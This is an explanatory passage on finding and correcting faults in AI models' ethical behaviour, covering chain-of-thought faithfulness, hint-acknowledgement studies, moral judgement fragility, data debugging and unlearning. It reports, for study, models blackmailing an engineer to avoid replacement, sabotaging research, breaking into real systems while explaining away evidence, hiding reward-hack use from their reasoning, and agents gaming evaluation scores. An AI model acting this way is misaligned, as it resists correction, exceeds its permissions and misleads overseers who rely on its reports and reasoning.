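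Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if the stated steps match the ones that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) notes that the actual steps are hard to observe, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in behaviour.

### One dilemma with the victims swapped

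The standard test is to change a detail that should not matter, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions the detail. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in which a car can continue straight or swerve, and four people will die either way.

| Version | If the car continues | If it swerves | GPT-5.2's choice | Choice that fits its stated principle |
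|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Four men die | Four women die | Continue | Continue |
| Swapped | Four women die | Four men die | Swerve | Continue |

In the original version of the dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Under that principle, the car should also continue in the swapped version, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The men died both times, so a preference for sparing women fits both choices, while the stated principle fits only the first. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation in the same dilemma.

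Each model answered each version only once, and a model that chose by coin toss whenever the numbers were equal would produce this pattern a quarter of the time. A developer should therefore run both versions several times. If the model continued in all ten runs of the original and swerved in all ten runs of the swapped version, the probability of getting the same result from coin tosses would be about one in a million.

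The test can detect only the influences that somebody thought to vary. An explanation that mentioned the victims' sex might still omit the effect of which group the prompt listed first. The test also cannot show whether GPT-5.2's learned tendency to favour women came from novels about shipwrecks or from raters' preferences.

### How often models mention a hint they used

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in prompts. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged sample questions so that the position of the correct answers followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes these explanations as rationalising answers that came from superficial cues.

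Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) then tested two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which the hint had affected the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that in these cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation was no more trustworthy than a short one. In another experiment, models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. An investigator who suspects that a reward taught the chatbot a shortcut can't expect its chain of thought to mention the shortcut.

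Young repeated the hint test with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. Each model answered once without a hint and once with each hint pointing to a wrong option. He counted only the 10,276 cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option. A language model then judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since the earlier test.

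The choice of judge matters a good deal. Young used a second method that accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The table compares the two methods on the same answers.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
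| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the disagreement about the professor probably comes from reasoning that mentions him but then presents the answer as reached independently. The single judge gave its lowest rates for the two hints that apply social pressure. This is a bad sign for the chatbot's developers, because a user who plainly wants permission to stop also applies social pressure.

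Users often see only the final answer, which reveals even less than the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, acknowledgements of hints appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For one of OpenAI's open models, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Developers who want to use stated reasons as evidence should therefore save the chain of thought.

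### After-the-fact reasons in moral judgement

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people make most moral judgements by quick intuition and use reasoning mainly to justify them afterwards. If he is right, people often don't know the sources of their own moral habits either. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) draws on his theory and reports that inducing emotions in models reversed up to 20 per cent of their yes-or-no moral judgements. This shows that something other than the facts of a case can change a model's verdict, but it doesn't show whether the model's explanation conceals that influence.

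*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides more direct evidence about explanations. The study had four models judge several retellings of each of 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent.

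In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Most models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, and three of the four models changed their verdict to blame him. Claude 3.7 called him paternalistic, and DeepSeek V3 wrote that he should have respected her autonomy. But he had questioned her choice in both versions, so these reasons don't explain why the verdict changed. A model could reasonably treat his certainty as evidence of a bad attitude, but then it should give that as a reason.

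Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that training has taught models to sound morally mature. They used Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles, to classify more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the responses, compared with about 20 per cent for people, and the choice of dilemma made little difference. If a model appeals to human dignity in every case, its explanation does little to help a developer find out what decided a particular case. Yu and colleagues also mention earlier evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

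In some models, Kasat and colleagues also found higher-stage justifications alongside choices they considered typical of lower stages. This evidence is weaker, because Kohlberg classified people by their reasoning, not their choices, and a person at any stage might steal the medicine in the Heinz dilemma. Overall, the models' reasons and choices were fairly closely associated.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) suggests that looking for reasoning that contradicts the answer would miss most cases of rationalisation. It examines models that gave in when told that an authority or a majority favoured the wrong answer. On moral questions, the reasoning reached the correct conclusion before the model answered wrongly in only 16 per cent of cases. In about 82 per cent, the pressure had already distorted the reasoning, so the wrong answer followed from it.

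Distorted reasoning can still be faithful. Suppose a model writes that an act is acceptable because most people approve of it. The argument is poor, but if approval did influence the decision, the developer can learn that from reading it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes models that chose to save the smaller of two groups after something in the context, such as an assigned role, pushed them towards that choice. When the researchers could identify a main reason in the chain of thought, it was usually that context.

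### Moral reasoning trajectories

These tests compare explanations with answers. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) instead examines how the reasoning develops. It defines a moral reasoning trajectory as the sequence of ethical frameworks that a model invokes in its intermediate steps. The model has to reason in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from several perspectives, and reach a judgement.

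For each step, a second language model divides 100 points among five ethical frameworks. These are based on duty, consequences, character, principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rules that self-interested people would agree to. The framework with the most points is dominant. If the dominant frameworks in four steps are duty, character, consequences and consequences, the dominant framework changes at two of the three transitions, which gives a drift rate of 0.67.

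Huang and colleagues applied this to 1,200 short scenarios and three models: GPT-5, a Llama model and a Qwen model. On average, the dominant framework changed in 55 to 58 per cent of transitions between steps, and only 16 to 18 per cent of trajectories kept the same one throughout. Switching isn't necessarily a fault. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, forcing a model to use one framework for all four steps lowered its accuracy from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent.

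The drift rates may exaggerate how much the reasoning changed. The dominant framework most often received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change in the scoring can count as a switch. Human annotators broadly agreed with the scores, with an average cosine similarity of 0.859, but when the points are spread widely, even quite different scores can have a high similarity. For example, giving every framework 20 points has a similarity of 0.90 to a split of 35, 25, 20, 10 and 10, even though the equal split has no dominant framework.

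Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the points from the internal activity of the Llama and Qwen models. The best probes had errors 17 to 22 per cent lower than a baseline that used only the step number. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about the frameworks, but not that the frameworks produced the verdict. They recorded the activity at the end of each written step, so a probe might detect only what the model had just written.

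Steering with a direction that separated consistent trajectories from drifting ones gave inconclusive results. It widened the accuracy advantage of consistent trajectories in Qwen from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points, but eliminated it in Llama. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which might account for some of the difference.

Huang and colleagues then tried to argue the models out of their judgements. The models gave way in 88.3 per cent of the attempts on drifting trajectories and 68.3 per cent of those on consistent ones. This suggests that a trajectory can help predict which judgements are fragile, though the 120 attempts involved only 40 trajectories and the significance test treated every attempt as independent. A model that chose its verdict first and then looked for arguments might also switch frameworks, so we can't tell from the trajectory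 alone whether a model was deliberating or rationalising.

### The case for using written reasoning

Researchers can test whether a written reasoning step affects a model's answer by changing the step. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short Claude models' chains of thought, inserted mistakes or reworded the text, and checked whether the answers changed. Young reports that the effect varied considerably between tasks. For some tasks, then, the written reasoning helped to produce the answer.

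There is also evidence of this in moral decisions. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies two models that sometimes act against their own moral judgement when they have an incentive to. Before acting, the models either reasoned about what was at stake or did an unrelated task of the same length. After moral reasoning, one model's violation rate under pressure was 30 per cent of its rate after the unrelated task, and the other's was 72 per cent. In the second model, naming the relevant norm accounted for about a third of the effect, so part of the benefit may have come from the reminder rather than the reasoning.

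Mayne and colleagues defend explanations on practical grounds. They argue that a faithful explanation should help somebody predict what the model will do in similar cases, and they measure the share of prediction errors that it removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from an explanation is the proportion by which it reduces an observer's prediction errors. If the observer is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, errors fall from 20 to 14 per cent, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 18 models and seven datasets, the average gain for each model was between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

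The gain was smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent on predicting diabetes. In the example above, a 6 per cent gain would raise the observer's accuracy only from 80 to 81.2 per cent. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model that gave them, led all five models making the predictions to the wrong answer. The method is still useful because it doesn't rely on planted hints, which Mayne and colleagues expect to sway capable models less and less.

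Developers can also learn from reasoning that is only sometimes faithful. Bowen Baker and colleagues made this argument in 2025 about monitoring, in which a reviewer or another model checks chains of thought for misbehaviour. If the chatbot writes that it will give the man permission to stop because he wants it, its developers have a strong lead. If it writes only about his autonomy, they can't rule out that his tiredness decided the answer. Such leads may become rarer, since OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, states that this model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

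### Dispositions that models can describe

A model may also be able to describe its general behaviour without having seen a description of it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing a risky gamble over a smaller, guaranteed reward. Although the training included no self-descriptions, the models could describe the behaviour afterwards.

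Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that would enable a model to describe its own learned behaviour. They trained one model on risky choices and then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. All its test answers described the learned behaviour correctly. A model trained to write insecure code described its behaviour correctly in 85 per cent of its answers. In each case, they trained only the smallest possible LoRA adapter in a single layer.

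They could also produce nearly the same self-descriptions without the adapter by adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity. This helps explain why the self-descriptions don't show which training examples were responsible. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activity by 1 in the direction of risk. A hundred examples that each contributed 0.01 would produce the same shift as ten that each contributed 0.1. If the model's self-description depends only on the total shift, it will be the same in both cases, just as the formula judge had the same two weights after three different training histories.

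A fixed shift might also explain the self-descriptions without any self-examination, by making the model favour risk in whatever it writes, including answers about itself. *Looking Inward* (2024) offers some evidence of real self-knowledge. Models trained to predict their own hypothetical behaviour predicted it more accurately than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when researchers changed that behaviour. But self-descriptions can be wrong. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites two studies in which models' stated moral positions differed from their decisions.

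None of these results shows that a model can report where a disposition came from. In one of their questions, Bozoukov and colleagues even tell the model that its developers have fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and ask which way. The question supplies the training stage and the topic, so the model adds only the direction. If the chatbot blamed raters who liked warm replies, it might be right. But it could give the same answer if the real cause were old forum threads, because its pretraining text probably includes many articles about how companies use ratings to train chatbots.

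The chatbot's description of its disposition could still help its developers choose which concept to look for in the training data. If the chatbot says that it tends to agree with people who are upset, the developers could test this on new questions about money, school and medicine. If its answers show that tendency, the developers could rank the training examples by that concept and use a retraining test to check whether the highest-ranked examples caused it.

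## Finding and correcting a fault in ethical behaviour

A retraining test is one step in a longer investigation. To correct the advice about the heart tablets, the chatbot's developers could proceed as follows:

1. Reproduce the behaviour and measure how often it occurs.
2. Find where it concentrates.
3. List rival causes, including causes outside training.
4. Change one thing in the training.
5. Train again and measure the behaviour.
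6. Test the new model in situations unlike those it trained on.
7. Look for side effects.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a similar routine, which they say has become standard at Anthropic.

Reproducing a fault can take many attempts. If the chatbot gives the dangerous advice in 2 per cent of its answers, a developer who asks 50 times has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it. With 150 attempts, the chance falls to 5 per cent. For the same reason, 150 good answers in a row after a repair do not rule out that the chatbot still gives the advice about 2 per cent of the time.

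The developers could find out where the fault is most common by asking about insulin instead of heart tablets, making the user cheerful, or removing the company's instructions. OpenAI similarly narrowed its search when it found that most mentions of goblins came from one personality. The developers would then need a training change for each suspected cause.

| Suspected cause | Change to the training | What it would mean if the advice improved |
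|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred warm replies | Repeat reinforcement learning with scores that ignore warmth | The preference probably contributed |
| Fine-tuning examples sided with the user | Remove them and repeat fine-tuning | Those examples probably contributed |
| Forum threads excused neglect | Remove them and repeat pretraining, perhaps with a smaller model | The threads probably contributed, at least in that model |
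| No example covered a tired carer who wants to stop something essential | Add such conversations, with good answers | Very little about the cause |

Adding good answers is often the best repair, but it might work whichever of the other causes was responsible.

### Three explanations for the blackmail

The blackmail scenario in Conmy's distillation experiments came from tests that Anthropic ran in 2025. In the scenario, the model discovers that the person about to have it replaced is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4's only real options were to accept being replaced or to attempt blackmail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Anthropic says it has not seen this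 behaviour in real use.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally encouraged such behaviour. Training in other skills might have worsened its conduct. Or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so that the model reverted to whatever its pretraining text made likely.

Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. In the blackmail test, the model could read and send email by itself. Anthropic now thinks this difference was largely responsible for the model's behaviour in the test.

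In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It did so much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it used the name Claude, although the rate for Claude was still quite high. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had linked good behaviour to the character called Claude, and that the model behaved worse when playing another character. Comparing names in this way needs no retraining, but the result would look the same if some reward had taught the model bad habits and safety training had then suppressed them mainly when it played Claude.

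A training experiment gives more direct evidence of the gap. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to some of the usual safety conversations, without changing the users' requests. Although the model never needed the tools, training that included these versions improved its conduct in the tests slightly but significantly faster than training on the plain conversations alone.

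The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning and found that the models' conduct improved, which suggests that the rewards were not encouraging misconduct. But they used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment shows little about rewards for programming and other skills. Anthropic had earlier found that learning to cheat on programming tasks could lead to sabotage.

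### Science fiction as the suspected source

A gap in safety training would explain why nothing prevented the blackmail, but not where the model got the idea. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. They think it most likely learned this from science fiction. In a statement on X quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

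To test the idea, the researchers had a language model write stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then fine-tuned it on general conversations. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other behaviours tested.

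They do not report the opposite experiment of removing the stories about evil AI, repeating pretraining and rerunning the blackmail test, which would have been very expensive. The results therefore show that good stories can reduce blackmail, but not that the stories about evil AI caused it. Conmy's experiments had the same limitation.

A later set of about 12,000 stories complicates the explanation further. Many showed the AI staying calm or setting healthy boundaries in ordinary difficult conversations. Adding the set to other training documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. If stories like these are enough, the repair may not depend on contradicting stories about murderous computers. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure why the stories work.

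Some press reports expressed more confidence than the researchers did. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic "has traced" the behaviour to science fiction, though the article later questions whether the explanation is complete. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* described tracing "through multiple layers of analysis". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* makes the same claim in its headline, but its text says only that the responses "may have originated" in such stories.

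Other researchers have tested removal on models they trained themselves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text and another 50 billion tokens of selected data. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced misconduct, so text about AI seems to contribute to it. On one set of questions, adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 51 per cent, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 per cent. Because the documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect than those about bad behaviour, the success of Anthropic's stories is weak evidence of how much harm the old ones did.

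### Repairs that explained the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which a model had a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The first training set, about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not use the unethical method, helped surprisingly little.

They then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the replies, and deleted the instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. The replies then discussed the ethics of the situation instead of only passing over the opportunity. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

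| Data added in fine-tuning | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good actions | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good actions and discussion of values | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, in a set nearly three times as large | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The model acted properly in all the near-copies, so good actions alone cannot explain the fall from 15 to 3 per cent. But the extra instructions also changed which values the replies expressed. Comparing replies that only stated those values with replies that argued for them would show how much the reasons contributed.

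The set of ethical advice was the most efficient, with 3 million tokens compared with about 85 million for the larger set of near-copies. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma of whether to pursue a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, so the rewriting produced most of the improvement.

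Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with good stories, also worked, reducing blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures cover only blackmail, so they are not comparable with the averages in the table.

### Why passing the original test was not enough

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, was trained on near-copies of the tests and almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies. Training on near-copies made the tests a worse measure of Sonnet 4.5's general behaviour.

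The toy model from the first section, which adds up the weights of the phrases in a case, shows how this can happen. Suppose that "threatens" has a weight of 1, and that three details of the scene (an affair, an email account and a planned shutdown) have weights of 0. The model then gives the threat a 73 per cent probability of being permissible. The developers label the threat "impermissible" and train the model until the probability falls to 12 per cent. Each training step changes all four weights equally, so each weight falls by 0.75 in total, and "threatens" still has a positive weight of 0.25.

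Now suppose they use ten scenes, each with three details of its own. "Threatens" appears in all ten, so its weight falls ten times as much as the weight of any one detail.

| Training | Weight of "threatens" | Probability of "permissible" in a training scene | In a scene with new details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| One scene | 0.25 | 12% | 56% |
| Ten scenes | −1.31 | 12% | 21% |

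The two trained models do equally well on the scenes they learned from. Only a scene with new details shows that one of them still tends to approve of threats.

According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the misconduct tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this score covers only their current tests, and that they cannot rule out harmful actions in other situations. The chatbot's developers should leave some questions out of the repair, such as ones about a neighbour's dog or a friend who depends on daily phone calls.

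### A repair that Anthropic left out

An investigation sometimes finds a useful repair without finding the cause. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Part of the problem was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, kept explaining away signs that it was on the real internet.

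The company searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning for the source but found no definitive cause. It found milder biased reasoning in 3.4 per cent of attempts early in training and 2.0 per cent late, so the rewards did not seem to be strengthening the habit.

However, Anthropic found a probable remedy that it had earlier rejected. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with some deliberately impossible tasks, in which the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get around the obstacle. The company released a version trained without these tasks because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake and doubts that the tasks caused much laziness.

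In a later comparison, Anthropic started from a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning. This copy averaged 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Further training with more such tasks lowered the score to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But the released model's training also included a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference. Changing one thing at a time would have made both the benefit and the supposed side effect easier to judge.

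### What different repairs leave in place

The developers can change the training data, the finished model or the instructions it receives.

| Repair | What it leaves in place | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Removing data and retraining | Whatever the remaining examples and earlier stages taught | The remaining examples may be enough to teach the fault |
| Adding counterexamples | The examples that taught the fault, and possibly the old association | The correction may work only in similar situations |
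| Unlearning or editing parameters | The training data, and possibly parts of the association elsewhere in the model | Related behaviour may suffer, and later training may restore the fault |
| An instruction at use | All of the model's parameters | The instruction may be missing, or the model may not follow it |

Removing data is the only one of these methods that also tests a theory about the fault's source. But when many examples teach the same thing, as in the experiment on bad career advice, deleting even the most influential fifth of them changes little. A fault can also persist because of earlier training stages. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) filtered examples of objectionable fan fiction out of a preference dataset, but training on the rest still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found many more such examples in the data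 for the previous stage.

Training on counterexamples can narrow a fault without removing it, as happened with Sonnet 4.5. It can also overcorrect. For example, a chatbot trained on hundreds of conversations about essential medicines might start warning every tired carer against taking an evening off.

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen examples from a finished model. A simple method reverses the training step:

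θ_new = θ_old + η ∇L(z, θ_old)

Raising the model's loss on the example makes the unwanted reply less likely. But the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of that reply, and it has no upper limit, so the developers have to stop or add a penalty before the process damages the model's other behaviour. The process also does not restore the model that would have existed without the example, because later training built on what the example had taught. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested models that had apparently unlearned a set of facts. Retraining on some of those facts brought accuracy on the others back to 88 per cent of its earlier level, so much of the information was still there. Moral habits may differ from facts in this respect, but developers would need to check them in the same way.

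Editing changes selected parameters directly, so developers must know which ones matter. The same parts of a model also often affect several behaviours. The attention heads that Liga and colleagues studied affected verdicts on forgetting a tent as well as on mocking a child, so weakening them to correct one moral judgement could easily disturb others.

An instruction takes minutes to add, so it is a sensible emergency measure. OpenAI used one to stop its coding agent from mentioning goblins. But a company that uses the same model without the instruction will still see the original behaviour.

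### Checking the data before training

A developer can also look for faults before the model learns them. Goodfire has a method for this, which it calls predictive data debugging. Bhalla and colleagues, who describe the method in detail, tested it mainly on the Dolci collection of paired replies.

They run both replies in each pair through the model before it trains on them, and use a sparse autoencoder to record which features become active. Related features form groups, and so do similar training pairs. For each group of pairs, the method then calculates

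difference = average preference for a feature inside the group − average preference outside it

where the preference is positive if the feature appears more often in the better replies. Subtracting the average outside the group removes general habits, such as a preference for longer replies. A developer might learn, for example, that the data rewards refusals of dangerous requests, or that it also rewards refusals of harmless ones.

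The predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in how groups of features changed during training (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58 per cent. The advice about the heart tablets would fall into this harder category, because it concerns one kind of user asking one kind of question. Bhalla and colleagues note that such groups of prompts often make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

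Several of the faults would be easy to miss. Some training pairs rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests presented as fiction. Others taught it to add links, almost always invented, when people asked for help with sensitive subjects. The model also learned to flatter people who asked nonsensical questions about physics, even though its scores on general tests for sycophancy hardly changed.

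Once the developers have found an unwanted lesson, they can filter the data or change the reward. According to the theory that Bhalla and colleagues use, the ideal result of training on a reward r is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. Suppose a warm reply and a blunt one are equally useful and equally likely at first, but warmth earns an extra point. If β is 1, training makes the warm reply 2.7 times as likely as the blunt one, which gives it a probability of 73 per cent. Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the warmth score from the reward. Subtracting one point returns the probability to 50 per cent, and subtracting two lowers it to 27 per cent. Filtering can at best stop the data from teaching a preference for warmth, while reward shaping can teach the opposite preference.

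In tests on four models with up to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. More specific faults were harder to correct. The researchers tried to prevent four, including the flattery about physics, but only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount, and they were not eliminated. Side effects were also common. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, others, such as emojis and tables, usually became less common too. Trying to make the chatbot less indulgent might similarly make it less patient.

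To test the method, the researchers rewrote the replies to 5 per cent of the prompts to mention goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and the researchers could use the method to identify the habit and greatly reduce it. Mentions of goblins are easy to spot, and Goodfire is building the method into a product, so independent tests on subtler faults would be useful. Such tests need access to a model's training data and earlier copies. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), which publishes these for its OLMo models, argues that this access lets researchers test by experiment which training choices changed a model's behaviour.

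### Faults that entered while the data were being prepared

A fault may come from the way the data was processed rather than from the original material. Developers usually clean, shorten and combine their data before training, and any of these steps can change what a model learns from an example. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses influence functions or TracIn to find the training examples that most affected a prediction, then traces each one back through a record of the processing steps, down to individual values.

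The bank that rejected black applicants could use a similar method. Suppose many of the most influential loan records had no income on file, and a script had filled each gap with the average income of the applicant's neighbourhood. The model could then learn to treat people differently according to where they lived, even without their addresses. Correcting the script would fix the problem and keep the records, whereas deleting them might hide it.

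Lazzaro and colleagues describe PROXAI as a demonstration. It inherits any errors in the influence estimates, so it could accurately trace the history of the wrong loans. It also relies on recording each step as the data pass through it, which an investigator who arrives years later cannot do.

### Repairs by automated researchers

Much of this work consists of proposing a change, training a model and running tests, so AI agents can do some of it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a study in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and social bias, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training on one processor for each proposed change.

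For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share = (score after training − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined three to five tests by multiplying the shares and taking the corresponding root (the geometric mean). Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.27 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving its results on only some of the tests.

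For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked towards a single test, the repair did not generalise. Training on near-copies of the blackmail scenario had similarly worked poorly elsewhere.

The side effects of the repairs are less certain. The models' ability to follow instructions fell after the repairs for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Every fall was within the margin of error, and the test could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the repairs had no real effect and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall by chance in only about one in a thousand studies. The results were not fully independent, since some used the same model and all used the same questions, but the pattern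 still suggests that the repairs made the models worse at following instructions.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 proposals, mostly by retesting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues report that none of these proposals became a final method.

Anthropic says that the agents achieved 85 per cent of the possible improvement on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. However, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of many attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to raise the alignment score of an early copy of the more capable Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent. This was close to the 72 per cent that the released version reached after Anthropic's full training.

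The agents read published explanations of each fault, but their score depended only on how the model behaved afterwards. They could therefore succeed without finding which training examples or rewards had caused the fault. They also needed tests to work towards, so the chatbot's developers would first have to notice that it sided with tired carers and write several different tests for that tendency, because a general test for sycophancy might miss it.

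## Systems built so that ethical decisions can be retraced

Some designers build a system so that anyone can follow a verdict back to the examples behind it, instead of tracing a fault after it appears. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes one of the clearest such systems, MedEthEx, an advice program for health workers. It learned an explicit rule from only four judged cases.

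### Four patients and one rule

MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves three duties from a standard textbook of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, for example because the patient has the facts wrong. The table gives the score of the correct action minus the score of the other one, so a negative number means the wrong action scored higher on that duty.

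| Case | Patient | Correct action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | Refuses a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
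| 4 | Refuses safe surgery on a large facial growth because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

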